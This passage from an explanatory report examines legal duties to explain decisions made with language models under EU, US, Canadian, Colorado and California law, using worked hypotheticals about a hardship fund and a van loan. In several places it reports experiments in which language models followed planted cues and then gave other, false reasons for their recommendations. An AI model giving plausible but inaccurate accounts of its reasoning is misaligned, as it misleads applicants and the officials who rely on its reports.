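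The easiest solution would be to copy out the reason the model gave. This would be concise and easy to understand, but if the reason was false, the council would not have stated the principles actually applied. The planted-cue experiments suggest this could happen often. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was also short and easy to read, but it did not account for the refusal.

The council could instead use the Court's suggestion about changes in the data. The council's deletion tests provide this kind of explanation. Without the sentence about the loan, the share of runs recommending refusal falls from 90% to 40%. The council can establish this without seeing inside the model. However, the Court was discussing credit profiles, and it left the Vienna court to judge whether such information was enough. A credit profile has a fixed set of entries, so someone can vary each in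 turn. With a letter, the council must decide what to vary, and it may never test the greeting or the tone.

On a strict reading of the judgment, a deployer that cannot identify the principles may not use the model for fully automated decisions, even if the model's complexity is the reason. On a looser reading, the council complies if it supplies its rules, the facts it used and honest test results. Neither CK's case nor the SCHUFA case involved a language model, so the Court did not have to choose between these readings. The word "actually" supports the strict reading. The looser reading fits the Court's advice, taken from the data protection authorities' guidelines, that organisations should find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria.

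The purpose of the right may be a better guide than either word. If the council told the applicant only that 90% of runs had recommended refusal, she would have nothing to contest unless it also sent the rules, the facts and the effect of removing each sentence. A court that followed the purpose could accept the fuller explanation and reject the percentage alone without deciding whether anyone can know a language model's principles.

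### The gap between deployer and developer

In the credit cases, Dun & Bradstreet and SCHUFA ran their own scoring systems, so the law applied to the organisations that knew the method. The developer of the council's model, by contrast, is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, because it handles the letter on the council's instructions. The duty to explain rests on the council as "controller", so the applicant's claim is against an organisation that cannot see the model's weights.

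A processor must, as far as possible, help the controller answer requests like hers. The developer could supply the exact version of the model, its settings and any reasoning text it had withheld from the council. It probably could not supply a reliable account of why the model recommended refusal, because the tools for reading a model's internal state still make too many mistakes. The most useful term the council could put in its contract may be a promise by the developer to keep each version of the model available for as long as an applicant can appeal.

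The AI Act's record-keeping duties should narrow the gap once they apply in December 2027. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they bind developers that sell AI systems in the EU, even if those developers are based elsewhere. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and developers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The developer's instructions must describe, where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output. Deployers must also tell people when they use a listed system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the applicant would know about the model without having to ask.

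The log may still be of little use to her. The Act does not require a benefits system to record the prompt and the full output, so the log might contain only the date and time an official used the model. Six months is also very short compared with CK's dispute, and an applicant who went to an ombudsman in the seventh month might find that the council had deleted the log. Article 86 does not entitle her to see it. Under the amended Act, a public body that enforces fundamental rights, such as an equality body, can ask the market surveillance authority for records, and the authority must obtain them from the developer or deployer where necessary.

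Under the AI Act, a deployer that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system. A council that used an ordinary chatbot in this way might therefore take on a developer's duties as well as its own. These include producing technical documentation, which the council can't write without help from the company that built the chatbot. That company has to cooperate, and the 2026 amendments made failure to do so punishable with a fine. But the duty to cooperate doesn't apply if the company has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so one line in its terms could leave the council without the help it needs.

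Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to businesses that build on them. For models released before then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation covers a model's capabilities, limitations and technical design, which would help a council choose a model but not explain a particular refusal.

### A usable right or a formality?

Supporters value an explanation mainly for what people can do with it. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) describes an explanation as often necessary for claiming compensation or taking legal action. The humanities grantees would probably agree, since they could add their discrimination claim only after the evidence about ChatGPT emerged.

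An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, welcomes Article 86 but expects it to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is secondary to the GDPR. Metikoš goes further and warns about explanations that only calm people down. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting is a good example, because it sounded like an answer and Vienna City Council accepted it.

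In CK's case, the courts recognised that the statement was inadequate, and the Court of Justice firmly tied the right to an explanation to the ability to contest a decision. But this took an order from a regulator, two Austrian courts and a reference to Luxembourg, over a contract worth €120 a year. Very few people would persist for so long, and an organisation that knows this has little reason to send a useful explanation at the first request.

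The ordinary right of access may be more useful to the hardship applicant than either right to an explanation. She can ask the council for a copy of her personal data, usually for free, with an answer due within a month. She does not have to prove that the decision was automated or that the system was high-risk. The copy should include the facts that the model extracted from her letter and what it wrote about her, such as "receives regular family support". She might not get the council's general instructions to the model, because those are not about her. The copy could also help her more than an explanation would, since people who saw only the data in the British credit experiment were the best at judging decisions.

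### The fine on Uber

The best-known enforcement of these rules in 2026 was against Uber. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL. Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. It had also deactivated accounts for low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL points to the "complete absence of human intervention" and notes that drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

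The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights association submitted to CNIL in 2020. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The events took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

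On the main charge, Uber's violation was letting its software decide alone, so the authority did not need to show that the software had misjudged any driver. A regulator could prove the same violation by a company using a language model without knowing how the model worked. Uber's case also suggests that a company might respond by having an employee approve each deactivation, which would protect drivers only if the employee looked at the evidence and could reverse the result.

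The fine does not compensate drivers for the income they lost, so they would have to claim that separately. A driver whom Uber had wrongly suspected of fraud would also want to clear his name, and would need to know which journeys had looked suspicious to do so.

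## Duties to give specific reasons in the United States and Canada

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons, whatever method they used to decide. Canada's federal government accepted a similar duty for its own automated decisions in 2019, and rules in Colorado and California are due to start on 1 January 2027. An organisation that relies on a language model may struggle to meet these duties because it has to explain a refusal without knowing why the model recommended it.

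### US credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires this statement to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", according to WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so giving "length of residence" as a reason can be enough.

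American lenders therefore have to explain less than the EU's highest court requires of organisations that make automated decisions. But the American duty also covers decisions that people make, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, applied the duty to complex algorithms in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that lenders had to give precise reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons. A general statement that the applicant had not met the lender's own standards was not enough. According to the legal news site JD Supra, using another company's model did not exempt lenders from this duty. In a second circular, in 2023, the bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form if it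 wasn't the real one.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

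The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. Two months later, *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, still described the duty to give specific reasons as current law. Applicants can also sue a lender for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. A lender with an unexplainable model now has less to fear from the CFPB, but in court it would have to argue for an exception that the regulation doesn't contain.

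### A loan refused because of bank statements

Suppose a delivery driver asks an American lender for $5,000 to replace his van. An employee gives a language model the lender's credit policy and three months of the driver's bank statements. The statements show earnings that vary from week to week, two overdrafts in August and a monthly donation to a mosque. The model recommends refusing the loan because "the applicant's employment is irregular".

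The sample form has a box for "temporary or irregular employment", which the employee could tick. She first runs the original statements and three altered versions through the model 200 times each. The model recommends refusal in 88% of runs with the original, 84% when the same earnings arrive in equal weekly amounts, and 86% when the donation becomes a gym membership. These differences are small enough to be chance. The figure falls to 31% when she removes the overdrafts and their fees. She also has to recalculate the balances in that version, because statements that don't add up might look forged.

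The overdrafts are therefore the best-supported reason for the refusal. The table compares four notices that the lender could send.

| Notice | Would it satisfy Regulation B? |
|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards." | No. It gives no specific reason. |
| "Information in your bank statements." | Probably not. It identifies the document but not what counted against him. |
| "Temporary or irregular employment." | No. It is specific, but the tests suggest it was not a principal reason. |
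| "Two overdrafts in August." | Probably, if the tests did not miss a more important factor. |

The third notice could harm the driver most, because it looks like a proper answer. He might spend weeks collecting letters from the delivery company when he needed to show that his bank had credited his pay two days late in August. With the fourth notice, he would know to go straight to his bank.

Like the council, the employee may have missed a factor she didn't think to vary. Testing the donation was particularly important because the Act prohibits religious discrimination. If changing the mosque to a gym had sharply reduced the refusals, an accurate notice would have been evidence of an unlawful decision. The lender should look for such effects before it uses the model on real applicants.

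The lender could avoid most of this uncertainty by adopting the compromise suggested for the council. It would use the model only to count overdrafts and apply a fixed limit itself.

### Canada's directive

Canada requires its federal departments to explain automated decisions. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, departments must announce in advance that an automated system will make all or part of a decision. Afterwards, they must give the people affected a "meaningful explanation" of how and why they made the decision. The OECD lists the directive as an example of its transparency principle in practice.

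The directive also covers systems that only support an official's decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. If a federal department ran the hardship fund, it could not avoid the duty by arguing that an official had signed the decision, though the council might try that argument under the EU's privacy law.

How much a department must do depends on the system's impact level. The department answers a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system on a scale from level 1, for little impact, to level 4, for very high impact. Outside experts must review systems at level 2 and above, according to the Government of Canada (2025). The original 2019 directive set these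 duties:

| Level | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A general explanation of common results, for example on a web page | The system may make it |
| 2 | An explanation of a refusal if the person asks | The system may make it |
| 3 and 4 | An explanation with every refusal | A person must make it |

A web page about common results would not have told the hardship applicant that her brother's loan was the problem. At level 2, she would have had to know that she could ask for an explanation. The strictest duties applied where a person made the final decision, but that person could still have copied the model's reason into the letter.

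The first version also left "meaningful" undefined. In its third review of the directive, the Government of Canada found that criteria for a meaningful explanation were "absent" and proposed adding some. Amendments in 2023 filled much of this gap by calling for an explanation of the system's role, the data, the criteria, the output and the principal factors behind the decision. The requirement to explain the principal factors closely resembles the American duty to give principal reasons and raises the same difficulty with a language model.

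The directive applies to generative AI because it defines systems by what they do, whatever technology they use. The government's guide to generative AI, first published in 2023, warns that the design of these models can limit a department's ability to make transparent, accountable and fair decisions. A department that couldn't identify the principal factors behind a decision would therefore have good reason to use the model for a smaller task or not at all.

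The directive requires departments to tell people about any existing way to challenge a decision, but it does not create a new appeal. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves but must publish the results, so outsiders can question a surprisingly low impact level. Checking whether the explanations are true would require an audit that compared a sample of refusal letters with the case files and reran the model.

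### Colorado's law and its unfinished rules

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) also describes a federal task force meant to challenge state AI laws.

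The new law covers decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. It applies where a system's output plays more than a minor part in a decision and affects the result. Tools that only summarise information for a person to review are exempt. A Colorado office could therefore use a tool like the one that summarises asylum interviews for Britain's Home Office, and it would not have to give anyone an explanation, even if the summary left out something important.

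Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The law itself doesn't explicitly require reasons, and it leaves the details to rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January.

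The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general's office proposed in August, would require deployers to state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but a reference to internal standards would not. If a reason is an inference, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. If a reason is a risk score, the deployer would have to give the person the score.

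A deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons does not comply with the August draft. The draft revives the position that the CFPB withdrew and applies it well beyond credit. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes that employers could not use a hiring tool in Colorado if its supplier could not provide the principal reasons for each result.

How strict this would be for language models depends on what the attorney general accepts as accurate. Any language model can supply a reason for each result, so the rule would exclude almost none of them if that were enough. Deployers would need tests like the lender's if they had to show that the reason was true, but the draft's section on notices doesn't describe a test.

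One of its sample notices is also vague. A school may tell a student that it reduced her scholarship partly because of "financial information contained in your bank statements". If the delivery driver received that reason, he wouldn't know whether to write about his earnings, his overdrafts or his donations.

The attorney general's office revised its proposals in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) responded for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. He objects most strongly to a presumption that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a result consistent with it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same result independently.

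Agreement alone is weak evidence. If a model and an official each refused 30% of applications at random, they would still agree in 58% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). But the applicant can't find out what the official would have decided without the model, whereas the deployer can keep a record of the official's own review. The October draft lets deployers rebut the presumption with such evidence, which seems a fair way to divide the burden.

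Crenshaw also opposes requiring disclosure of the system's final score or recommendation to people who request it, since companies fear that someone could use such outputs to copy a model. One applicant's score, however, would reveal very little about a model. He would rather disclose only the categories of data behind the score, but then the driver might learn only that the lender had used "bank transactions".

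### Correction, review and enforcement in Colorado

People in Colorado will be able to have wrong facts corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Language models can easily blur the distinction between a fact, such as "two overdrafts in August", and an opinion, such as "manages money poorly". "Receives regular family support" could be a factual mistake or an opinion based on a £400 loan, and a deployer that didn't want to correct it would call it an opinion.

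The law also provides for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply defer to the system. For the hardship applicant, someone would read her letter, which might help her more than any explanation of the model. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. Understanding those factors may be impossible with a language model, but a reviewer who has the letter and the rules can still decide the case properly. A company might argue that reviewing small claims costs too much to be commercially reasonable.

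Deployers must keep records for three years, compared with the six-month minimum for logs in the EU's AI Act. The records must be enough to show compliance, but the law mentions only items such as version numbers and lists of changes. It doesn't specifically require deployers to keep the prompt or the full output, and nobody could repeat the lender's tests without them.

Developers must give deployers the information they reasonably need for their notices, but only if the developer marketed, configured or licensed its system for such decisions. A company that used an ordinary chatbot on its own initiative would still have to give applicants an explanation, and might get no help from the chatbot's developer.

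Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, because the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, a first offender will usually have 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. A notice with a plausible but false reason would seldom look egregious, so it could easily escape attention. In October, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

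### California's right to opt out or appeal

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). They are part of the state's privacy law and reach fewer organisations. They cover only businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle data on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Unlike Colorado's law, they do not cover insurance or public benefits (DLA Piper, 2026).

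They also apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, they don't cover a business if an employee knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other information, and has authority to change the decision. The delivery driver's lender could therefore avoid the rules by having an employee read his statements properly. He would benefit if the employee did this, but he would find it hard to tell whether she had.

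Where the rules apply, people can ask for the system's purpose and logic, its output about them, and an explanation of how the business used that output. The rules on automated decisions don't mention correction, although California's privacy law gives people a general right to correct data.

The business must usually let people opt out of automated decision-making before the decision. If it does not, it must offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. Some tools for hiring and admissions are exempt. Someone who opts out does not need an explanation of a model's refusal. An appeal could also succeed without an explanation if the reviewer assessed the evidence afresh, without having seen the model's answer.

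### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

Debevoise argues that people who demand explanations from AI overestimate how well humans can explain their own decisions. A loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy affected a refusal. Lawyers who interview the same student for a job may each give a different reason for hiring her. In such cases, people accept a statement of the main factors without a full account of how the decision-maker weighed them. Debevoise calls this "rationale explainability" and believes that most decisions made with generative AI can already meet a comparable standard.

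Psychology supports this argument more strongly than Debevoise does. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all denied it. In the planted-cue experiments, language models similarly followed a cue and then gave other reasons.

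The comparison shows that the law should not require a full account of a model's workings, and American credit law doesn't require one. But the comparison doesn't show that language models can meet the lower standard of giving specific reasons. In Debevoise's hypothetical, an AI tool scores CVs and can report the two factors that weighed most heavily. Yet Debevoise also accepts that a model's explanation of its own output "almost certainly won't be accurate". If so, the reasons must come from another source, such as, in lending, the lender's tests on the bank statements.

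Scale makes a model's mistakes more serious. Suppose a lender has 50 loan officers who each handle 1,000 applications a year. An officer who gives too much weight to overdrafts will treat up to 1,000 people unfairly, while a model with the same fault could affect all 50,000. If other lenders rent the same model, an applicant may also face the same mistake wherever she applies.

But a model that handles so many cases is also easier to test than a loan officer. The employee could run the driver's statements through the model 200 times with and without the overdrafts, while a loan officer would remember the file. In this respect, a lender has less excuse for giving a false reason when a model made the recommendation, because the lender could have checked the reason.

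A lawyer can also cross-examine a person about a decision. Fox had to answer lawyers' questions under oath in the humanities grants case and could have been prosecuted for lying. A lawyer who questioned the model would get only more self-explanations. Cross-examination can still miss the real reason for a decision, since the shoppers would have sincerely sworn that position didn't matter. It is also far too expensive for most people who have lost a small grant or loan.

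An organisation is responsible for a mistake whether a person or a model made it. Colorado's law explicitly rules out using an automated system as a defence to existing legal duties, and the judge in the grants case similarly refused to let the government blame ChatGPT. Within the organisation, however, a loan officer who invents reasons can lose her job, so she has an incentive to be careful. A lender can change its prompt or replace its model but can't hold the model to account, so it needs an employee with the time and authority to test the model's reasons and reject them.

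The lender can also commit itself to the reason it gives. If it tells the driver that it refused him because of two overdrafts, and he proves that his bank caused them, the lender could approve the loan without running the model again. The driver would get his van even if the overdrafts had not actually caused the model's decision.
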